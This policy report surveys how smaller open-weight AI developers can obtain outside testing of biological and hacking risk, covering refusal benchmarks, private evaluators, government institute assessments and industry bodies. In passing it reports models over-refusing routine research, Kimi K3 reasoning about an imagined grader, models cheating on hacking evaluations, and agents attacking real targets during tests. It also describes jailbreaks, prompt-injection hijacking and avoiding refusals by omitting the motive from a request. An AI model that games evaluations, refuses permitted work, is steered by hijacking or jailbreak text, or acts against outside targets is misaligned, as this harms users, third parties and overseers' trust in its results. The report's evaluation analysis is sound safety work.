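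Results from other refusal tests differ even more. *RefusalBench* gave 19 models the same biology prompts in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. The developer's country did not predict how often a model refused. A leaderboard from appliedscientific appears to put the refusal rate at about 95 percent for Kimi K2.6 and zero for DeepSeek R1, but SecureBio had found a rate below 30 percent for Kimi K2.6 on BioTIER. The two tests used different prompts, and services that host open-weight models can add their own filters, so a buyer can't assume that one published refusal rate applies to every copy of Kimi.

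For *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the biology software company LatchBio used tests that resemble real research. It gave 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard to 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Many refused the routine work at least as often as the hazardous work, which suggests that they were reacting to alarming words rather than actual danger.

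Kimi K3 also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes seven kinds of this behaviour. In one run, Kimi K3 reasoned about what a grader would check, although there was no grader, and then refused to help. It might also have refused a real user, but the test result alone can't establish that.

### An independent hacking comparison

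Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lets outsiders check one of Reflection's claims. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and names no client for the work. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete any of its CyScenarioBench tasks, which require a long sequence of attacks. Closed models first did so in early 2026.

Irregular's evaluation of Beam used tasks from the same set, and Beam completed none of them. This supports Reflection's argument that people could already download a model at least as good at hacking as Beam. The result is better evidence than Reflection's own comparison because Irregular tested both models, though it may not have used the same software or time limits for both.

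Kimi K3 completed none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set, which involve finding new weaknesses in real systems, though it made progress on some of them.

### Payment, scope and publication

Evaluators depend on developers for early access and sometimes for money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It promises to disclose which arrangement applied and refuses any payment that depends on the results.

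SecureBio also chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but can't have results removed just because they are unfavourable. Many of these rules come from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's industry standard, which SecureBio helped to write.

These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but an evaluator that discloses a payment still has an interest in getting more work. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may also lose early access to the developer's next model, which unpaid evaluators need too.

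SecureBio has published some unflattering results anyway. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused only 66 percent of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refused more than 90 percent. The finding about GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals is weaker evidence of independence, because OpenAI had fixed the problem before SecureBio published it. A harder test of independence would be a serious problem that the developer refused to fix. SecureBio promises to publish where disclosure is "appropriate", which leaves it to decide whether to publish in such a case.

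Marshall and colleagues disclose that several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, and they state that funders had no role in the test or the analysis. They don't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether any of the ten developers in the ranking contributed.

The scope of an evaluation may matter more than who pays for it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges that companies often set the scope of testing themselves and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. Irregular judged Beam only in the form it tested. Even a completely independent evaluator would miss the main risk of open weights if its contract covered only the version with refusals intact.

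SecureBio suggests the US government require independent biological testing of every model it buys, and offer legal protection to developers that test their models and fix the problems they find. SecureBio would gain business from the testing requirement. Evaluators would depend less on developers if the government also chose the evaluators and paid for their work. For now, a small developer probably has less influence over an evaluator than OpenAI does because it brings less future work, but it may wait longer for an assessment for the same reason.

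## Tests by government institutes

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, and they don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. They may test a model before release under an agreement with the developer, or test one that any customer can already use or download. A developer with an agreement can learn the results while it still has time to change the model; otherwise, it may not see them until they are published.

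### Who has an agreement

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The news site MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It does not appear to have announced any agreement since then, or any with Reflection, Ai2, Moonshot or Z.ai.

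Of the signatories, xAI is most like a smaller developer, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also release open weights, but CAISI doesn't specify whether the agreements cover those models.

Under the agreements, the government can test a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. In return, the developer gets findings it can use to improve the model, though CAISI describes such improvements as voluntary. This would suit a company with no biologists, because the government would supply the specialists and test the model without safeguards.

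CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. It did not list them, so outsiders can't tell whether any involved a smaller developer.

The White House has since drawn up a separate, voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which so far excludes open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials told companies on 4 August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. The government would have 30 days to review a model before release, nearly three times as long as Reflection and Moonshot each left between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

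*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited reports that the White House was preparing to add powerful ones.

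A small company would struggle to find out how the White House's framework for testing AI models applies to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, and companies that officials did not invite to the August briefings had no other way to learn what was in it. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. The review is mainly about hacking, so a developer worried about biology might gain little from joining.

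Developers could also ask Britain's institute, UK AISI, but it has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, nearly the same list as CAISI's. The Trump administration also gave American companies a reason to stay away when it asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration has dropped the request.

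### The joint test of Kimi K3

In the best-known government test of a smaller developer's model, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the week after its launch. Customers could use the model from 16 July 2026, the institutes published their results on 23 July, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July.

UK AISI and CAISI don't mention any agreement with Moonshot or help from it, so it isn't known whether the company took part. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public, so the institutes had to use a copy hosted by someone else. They report that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to some of their hacking tests.

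One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The highest level of attack is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them. The institutes estimate that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it. The table combines their results with the more exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

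| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models and ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying either kind of attack.

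The zero and the one in this table are imprecise estimates of the true success rates. If Kimi K3 has the same chance *p* of success on each of the 41 flaws and the results are independent, its chance of failing on all of them is (1 − *p*)^41. That chance drops to 2.5 percent when *p* is about 8.6 percent, so by the usual 95 percent standard, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 percent. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate of 0.3 to 45 percent, the same range as for Beam's ten novices.

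The gap in full code execution is far too large to be luck, but luck is harder to rule out for the gap in completed network attacks. If two models were equally good, an exact test gives about a 6 percent chance of results as far apart as one and six out of ten, and about a 2 percent chance for one and seven.

The 41 results aren't independent either, since all the flaws are in one program. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge about V8 could fail on every flaw and still succeed against other software.

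### Why the result helps defenders more than it clears the model

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from a single success that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly protected company network on its own, if someone had already given it access to the network and told it to attack. One success is enough for a defender to act on, and companies with such networks had at least a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

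Attackers can also try again. If the true success rate is 10 percent, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Seven attempts at GLM-5.2's price would cost about $320, though Kimi K3's price may differ. Repeated attempts on a real network might also set off alarms. The simulated network was easier than a real one in that it had no defenders, no penalty for triggering alerts, and a route its builders had deliberately included.

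Clearing a model for release takes much more evidence. It requires showing that a capable attacker could not get dangerous help from the model, which a short series of tests on an unmodified model can't do. The institutes did not train Kimi K3 further for hacking, and they stopped each network attack at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). In other research, UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and which tasks they can solve. The institutes also did not say what score would have led them to advise Moonshot to keep the weights private.

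The Decoder suggests a reason why the missing test of a modified Kimi K3 could matter. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking, which could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on these hacking tests. Both the accusation and the explanation are unproven, but if they are right, training Kimi K3 on hacking data might close some of the gap.

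Models can also cheat on hacking tests by finding a shortcut to the answer, which may make them look more skilled than they are. Two days before the Kimi K3 results came out, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The joint assessment doesn't mention whether Kimi K3 cheated.

Irregular's later tests give some support to the overall picture, since Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to complete any of that company's long attack tasks. UK AISI planned to run its full set of hacking tests on the model once the weights were public, but its blog listed no such follow-up by 26 October.

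### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 more thoroughly because Z.ai released the weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, so it needed nothing from Z.ai. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July, a month after the weights became available.

The assessment sets CAISI's findings beside Z.ai's own claims, which makes it a rare outside check on a smaller developer.

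| Subject | What CAISI found | What Z.ai had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Significantly below Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test | Ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Hacking ability | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | No results |
| Resistance to hijacking | No published attack succeeded | No results |
| Refusal of hacking requests | Refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused to build exploits | No results |
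| Refusal of sensitive biology questions | Answered far more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models | No results |

Z.ai seems to have reported its scores honestly. CAISI reproduced its results on two public benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics, but disagreed with its broader claim about programming. On a private test in which a model rewrites software in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. On a well-known public programming benchmark, the gap was only about 12 points. The private test is probably the better measure of programming ability, because it can't have been in GLM-5.2's training data.

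GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of a set of difficult capture-the-flag hacking challenges, compared with 48.4 percent for Opus 4.8 and 70.5 percent for GPT-5.5. UK AISI had also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on its own narrow hacking tasks. The two institutes reached the same conclusion with different tests, so it is less likely to be an accident of test design.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended heavily on their wording, so an attacker could avoid refusals by leaving out the motive. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added published jailbreaks. On ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning harm to anyone, it never refused in runs of up to 300 messages.

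The hijacking result concerns attacks that hide instructions in an email or document so that a model working for one person obeys someone else. Resistance to these attacks protects the model's users but does not stop them from misusing the model.

CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Removing them would probably have made little difference to the hacking scores, since the model rarely refused. CAISI acknowledges that its refusal results measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

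GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in this assessment and 24.4 percent in the joint test of Kimi K3, a larger difference than expected from CAISI's margin of error. Neither document explains the gap, so small differences between government scores deserve little weight.

The choice of comparison models matters more. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, far behind the closed models the institutes compared it with, which averaged 76.2 percent. It was much closer to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment lists at 40.7 and 38.1 percent. GPT-5.5 was only about three months older than Kimi K3. "Significantly below the frontier" was accurate in July, but the gap partly reflected how fast the frontier had just moved.

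### Biology is almost missing

The test of Kimi K3 did not cover biology. On biology, CAISI tested only whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions and in how much detail. CAISI says the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a confident wrong answer would count the same as a correct one. CAISI reports how many hacking requests it used, but not how many biology questions.

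GLM-5.2 also took two science tests that include some biology. It scored 91.4 percent on graduate-level multiple-choice questions, about the same as Opus 4.8. These tests mix biology with physics and chemistry and don't cover weapons or laboratory troubleshooting, so they can't replace tests like the Virology Capabilities Test.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship and for skill at hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It published nothing on biological misuse or on whether the model refused dangerous requests.

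In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of open-weight models trained on proteins, which biologists use as design tools. It examined whether removing data before training works as a safeguard. The institute found the method effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The study provides government evidence about biological risk from open weights, but it covers a safeguard for specialist tools, not how much a chatbot would help a novice.

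No government institute appears to have published a test of how much a named open-weight language model could help someone make a biological weapon. The institutes may well have run such tests. UK AISI was testing leading models for chemical and biological abilities by May 2024, and CAISI has a contract with SecureBio and agreements that provide for classified work. Governments have good reasons to keep the details of biological tests secret, but they could publish an overall judgment without releasing the test questions.

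For now, a small developer can use a government result as a baseline for its model's hacking ability, but for biology it has to rely on Reflection's scores or private evaluators such as SecureBio.

### Help for small developers

UK AISI has helped small developers more through research than through testing. Its best-known research project of this kind was with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and publishes open models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the two organisations and elsewhere studied whether a developer could keep a model from learning dangerous biological information by removing it from the training data.

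The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to flag potentially dangerous documents in the training data, then used a small language model to choose which of those to remove. This filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered, and then attacked them by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats.

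The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text, which was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods that add safeguards after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a model with a search engine might recover much of what the filter removed.

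This is encouraging for a company without biologists, because it could reuse a filter that specialists had already designed. It also suggests that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss, which cut several biology datasets by about half, may have had a weak effect because it removed too little. However, the models were small, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, which is only part of what an attacker needs. The result may not hold for a model a hundred times larger that can deduce facts missing from its training data.

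The finding about protein models is another reason for caution, since fine-tuning may undo the filtering in those models. This may be because a protein model needs only a modest set of sequences to recover the missing material, whereas a chatbot has to relearn a broad body of written knowledge.

Small developers can also use the institutes' tools. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, along with dozens of ready-made evaluations. CAISI used Inspect to test GLM-5.2, and both of the hacking benchmarks it reported for that model are public. A start-up with a few capable engineers could therefore repeat much of CAISI's hacking assessment on its own model before release and compare its scores with published ones.

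A small company running hacking tests for the first time would need a well-sealed test environment. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI specialises in such tests, so a company new to them should take the danger seriously.

### Institutes in other countries

In China, the nearest equivalent is Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory. Its 2025 assessment included Chinese open-weight models and covered biological risk in more depth than anything CAISI has published about them, but for most of the models it concluded only that the lab could not rule out elevated risk. Concordia AI, the social enterprise that wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, runs a public platform that scores released models on benchmarks for biological, chemical and hacking risk. Chinese developers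 would probably find both organizations easier to work with than an American agency.

Singapore, Japan and the European Union work with Britain and the United States in an international network of institutes. In July 2025, UK AISI described a joint exercise on testing AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Such exercises help institutes agree on how to test, and a small developer can learn from the methods, but they don't assess the risks of a particular model. Singapore, Japan and the European Union don't seem to have published anything like CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

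The EU may be the first to change that for biology, through its AI Office's three-year contract with SecureBio and its partners. Whether small developers benefit will depend on which models the AI Office chooses to test and how much it publishes.

### Can a rival's government test fairly?

Moonshot and Z.ai could fairly object that CAISI is not a neutral party. CAISI says part of its job is to inform the US government about "the state of international AI competition", and it is the American industry's main point of contact in government. Its charts compare American models with Chinese ones. It also measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which was about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Those results may matter to a buyer, but they don't measure weapons or hacking risk.

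Others use the findings for political ends. An article critical of Chinese AI in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

A tester with a stake in the results could distort them in either direction. An official has a reason to find Chinese models weak if the goal is to show that America is winning, or dangerous if the goal is to restrict them. Underestimating the models is worse for safety, because defenders would prepare too little.

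CAISI's description of Kimi K2 Thinking leans slightly toward understating the model's progress. CAISI called it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied at 40 percent on Cybench. But on CVE-Bench, the other hacking test, CAISI published scores of 50.5 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking and 36.7 percent for DeepSeek, a difference many readers would call substantial.

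CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. CAISI's hacking result matches that of UK AISI, which has less stake in the competition between American and Chinese developers, though Britain is an American ally and UK AISI works closely with American companies. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while UK AISI measured a gap of five months. CAISI was measuring ability across many fields and UK AISI only narrow hacking tasks, so the difference isn't evidence of bias.

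Public weights are the best protection against a biased test, because Z.ai or a university in any country can run GLM-5.2 on the same public benchmarks and publish different results. Outside researchers cannot do this for the American models that CAISI tested with their safeguards switched off, so the size of the gap between those models and GLM-5.2 is harder to verify than GLM-5.2's scores.

A more serious weakness is that CAISI's refusal tests of GLM-5.2 compared closed American models, running with their companies' filters, with open-weight Chinese models running without any. People would normally use the models this way, but CAISI presents the results as a difference between American and Chinese models, when much of it may be a difference between closed and open ones. On BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored much closer to GLM-5.2 than to the closed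 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

CAISI could separate the two effects by running the same tests on Beam, Muse Spark Open and Ergo. It would not need an agreement with Reflection, Meta or Amazon, because all three have published their weights.

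## Shared industry bodies and what non-members can use

A developer that no government institute chooses to test might turn to industry bodies for help. The Frontier Model Forum develops safety methods with six large companies and publishes some of them. The Open Secure AI Alliance, started in July 2026, has far more members but works on computer security. Neither appears to test models for small companies, so non-members have to rely on the other work these groups share.

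### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and no company seems to have joined since. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had the same six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria:

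- **Ability:** the company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record:** it must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports research and outside evaluation.
- **Willingness to contribute:** it must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

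A developer must show that it already follows safety practices before it can join the body that helps develop them. For example, a company that wanted to join to learn how to assess biological risk would already need published guidelines for assessing it.

The Forum explains the rule only by saying that it wants to use its members' technical and operational expertise to benefit everyone working on AI safety, so it looks for companies with expertise to offer. It doesn't explain why the safety record has to come first. One likely reason is that members exchange jailbreaks and details of dangerous abilities, which they would hesitate to give a company with weak controls. A careless company could also cite its membership as evidence that it is safe. These are good reasons to restrict confidential material, but the Forum could still offer beginners a junior membership with workshops and advice.

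The safety record criterion may be easier to meet than it sounds. The Forum asks for published guidelines and a review process, and a company could write both from METR's free template without a virologist on staff. Reflection might already meet much of this criterion, since it has its own framework and several outside evaluators. The first criterion, deploying a frontier model at scale, is harder to meet because a ten-person team can't do that, however careful it is.

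Membership fees could also be an obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't list a fee, but its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its operating revenue for the 2025 financial year as $3 million. If the six members contributed all of that in equal shares, each paid $500,000, or $1.5 million over the minimum three years. Reflection, however, spends far more than that on computing every week.

Chinese developers would face a political obstacle too. Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign rivals could copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, and that openly releasing the copies would help attackers of all kinds. The White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model, so Anthropic seems unlikely to welcome Moonshot as a fellow member.

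### What anyone can read

As of 31 July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, all free to read. Five of the briefs are mainly about biology.

Two of those are taxonomies. One classifies biological tests by method and area of biology, and the other classifies ways of preventing biological misuse. A ten-person team could compare its own tests and safeguards with the two lists to find gaps, which would help it decide what to ask a hired evaluator for. It would still have to get the tests themselves from somewhere else.

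The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information from biological tests by who should see it.

| Who should see it | What the Forum puts in this tier |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general method, an example question, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
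| Only those who need it, such as the model's developer, an evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses of a model, biological training data, private test questions |

A small team could use the first tier as an outline for its model card, alongside the STREAM checklist. But a company without biologists most needs the threat models and interpretation in the second tier. The Forum says a trusted network could include other AI developers, but doesn't explain how a developer joins one.

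This guidance recommends that reports on benchmarks include one example question with any hazardous details removed, but the three reports from Forum members that Reed and colleagues examined included none.

Part of the guidance is also a poor fit for open-weight models. The Forum suggests keeping a model's specific weaknesses private until the developer has patched them, or for a set period such as 12 months. Copies people had already downloaded would still have the weakness when the period ended.

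The newest biology brief is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), on AI agents that operate specialised biology software. Such software usually requires expertise in both biology and computing, but an agent could choose the right program, prepare its data, run it and explain the results to someone who has neither. The Forum recommends testing agents and tools together, and checking whether an agent can rebuild tools or datasets that their makers restricted.

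A ten-person team could connect its model to a few public biology programs and measure how well the model runs them, but it would need a biologist to decide which sequences of steps would be dangerous. Much of the Forum's advice on safeguards, such as monitoring what an agent does and limiting access to risky tools, assumes that the developer controls the service. The brief is therefore more useful to an open-weight developer for planning tests than for choosing safeguards.

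### Tests that the Forum helped to fund

The Virology Capabilities Test is the most useful shared resource for a smaller developer. SecureBio built it with support from the AI Safety Fund, whose funders are the Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors. The original version had 322 questions, many with microscope images and photographs from laboratory work.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology may use the questions. Membership isn't required, and at least two non-members, xAI and Reflection AI, have published scores. Reflection AI ran only the 107 questions that don't need images, out of 279 in the July 2026 version.

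A ten-person team could ask SecureBio for access, run the text questions in about a day, and compare its model's score with published scores for experts and other models. It would need to convince SecureBio that it has a genuine safety purpose and can keep the questions secure. A small company's "safety team" might be one engineer who works on safety part-time.

The team could use the score to judge whether its model knows more practical virology than existing models. Most recent models already outscore the experts, so a high score no longer identifies an unusually dangerous model. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

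Nemesys Insights used the fund's support to write a second test, with about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons organised by the steps an attacker would follow. In June 2025 the Forum was withholding the prompts until it had reviewed whether publishing them would help attackers. The review was still pending when the Forum wrote its annual report, some time after November. A developer without access to the prompts can still copy the approach of matching questions to the steps of an attack.

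The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, also paid for a large laboratory study. Under the plan, novices would attempt a multi-step procedure at Biosafety Level 2, which covers work with moderately hazardous organisms. One group would have a leading AI model and the other only the internet. Reflection's trial of 20 people had no such comparison with ordinary tools. A ten-person team could not run a study like this, but it could use the results as a reference if its own model is weaker than the one in the study. The plan gave an independent board of biosafety and national security experts a say in whether and when to release the results.

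### What only members see

The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share confidential information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes three categories of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking.

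In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer "dual-use" prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and datasets for testing the answers.

A company without biologists would probably gain more from that guidance than from any of the public briefs. The jailbreak collections would be less useful to an open-weight developer, since attackers can retrain the model to stop refusing. Any developer would benefit from an early warning that models had acquired a new dangerous skill, because the developer could test for the skill before publishing its weights.

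A ten-person team outside the Forum can't use any of this yet. The closest substitute is BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, in which specialists have already decided which biology questions a model should answer. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". That could include a company like Reflection, but a very small one would probably have to wait. The Forum had listed no announcement of the trial by the end of July.

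### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. Its founders included Cisco, IBM, Hugging Face and the open-weight developer Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). The alliance aims to give people who defend computer systems open AI tools they can trust and control.

The Open Secure AI Alliance grew from roughly two dozen members to more than 120 in about a week. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by 4 August. Amazon had joined, and The Stack lists Microsoft and Mistral as members. At least two companies therefore belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts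 open-source projects, on 2 September.

The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google doesn't show that they refuse to work with Nvidia, since all four had joined Akrites in June. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) set up to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software, doesn't assess AI models.

The alliance's main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. Under the draft published on 4 August, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would tell anyone affected, look for recurring failures, and publish advice based on the evidence. It would be governed independently and would treat open and proprietary systems alike.

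Neither the Linux Foundation nor Nvidia mentions biological misuse in its description of SAFE. The proposal also doesn't provide for biologists to judge any reports that a model gave dangerous biological help.

SAFE also offers guidance, not a testing service, though it might eventually publish reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists testing software that several members already give away. NVIDIA's Garak checks models for data leaks and known jailbreaks, and Microsoft's PyRIT automates red-teaming. A ten-person team could use either to send its model thousands of hostile prompts before release. For a biological test, the team would still need suitable prompts and someone qualified to judge the answers.

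SAFE could help a small company test a model's hacking ability safely. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. A company setting up its first hacking test could learn from a detailed account of that mistake.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's wider approach suits companies that run AI agents better than developers that publish weights. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), the alliance believes security depends on the whole system around a model, including identity checks, permissions and monitoring. An attacker who downloads a model's weights can run it without any of these protections.

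### Pooled testing in practice

No smaller developer appears to have had a model tested by a shared industry service. Reflection used several outside firms but did not name an industry body that arranged the work or combined the results. The closest developers come to pooling their testing is using common question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which each developer runs and interprets for itself.

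A new group may help with the interpretation. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes regular meetings of people in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who evaluate the biological abilities of AI models. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the group with Concordia AI, and SecureBio provides technical advice.

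The group plans an exercise in which participants use the same test result to decide on safeguards and release. If they disagree, the group will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or had different limits. A written account of the exercise could be very useful to a company that has a score but doesn't know what to do with it. The group also plans a common template for reporting results.

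People attend NTI's group by invitation and may discuss only public information. The group won't test or certify models, exchange test questions, or make release decisions for anyone. A ten-person developer that does its own biological evaluations could ask to take part, but one that doesn't will have to wait for the group's published work.

### The case for pooling

The simplest argument for sharing tests is that it saves developers money. If a test costs *F* to write and *c* to run on one model, and *n* developers share it, each pays *F*/*n* + *c*. The AI Safety Fund's second round gave 11 projects more than $5.2 million, or about $470,000 each on average. Some of those projects had nothing to do with biology, but if a new biological test cost that much to write, a developer acting alone would pay $470,000 before testing anything, while 20 developers sharing it would pay $23,500 each.

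Sharing also makes better use of scarce experts, who might otherwise write similar questions again and again for different companies.

Hazardous material is also safer with fewer holders. If each organisation that holds a set of dangerous questions has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 30 independent holders will leak it is about 45 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and a central collection would attract more thieves, so the real advantage of having a single holder may be smaller.

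SecureBio already works partly this way. When it runs private tests for developers, it keeps the answers to itself and reports only overall scores. It also puts unique strings of text in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. This approach can work for a company without secure facilities, because the company never needs to hold the questions.

A shared tester using one method would also make results easier to compare than Reflection's and SecureBio's conflicting refusal rates for gpt-oss-120b.

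### The case against

A shared body may favor the companies that fund it. The Forum's board has one executive from each member company, so smaller developers outside the Forum have no vote on the methods it recommends. Those methods can still reach them through formal standards, since Meserole also told Congress that the Forum contributes to work on these. If a standard required developers to monitor users, for example, a developer of closed models could comply but one that releases open weights could not.

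The standard could still be fair even if it helped incumbents. Most of the Forum's members have released open-weight models, so their interests are mixed. Nvidia has the opposite incentive in the Open Secure AI Alliance, because it publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them.

Pooling would also require rivals to share sensitive information. A developer might have to hand over an unreleased model, reveal its release date, or let competitors learn that it failed a test. Handing over the model matters less if its weights will soon be public, but a bad result could still deter investors. An independent laboratory that reported to each developer separately would solve most of this problem.

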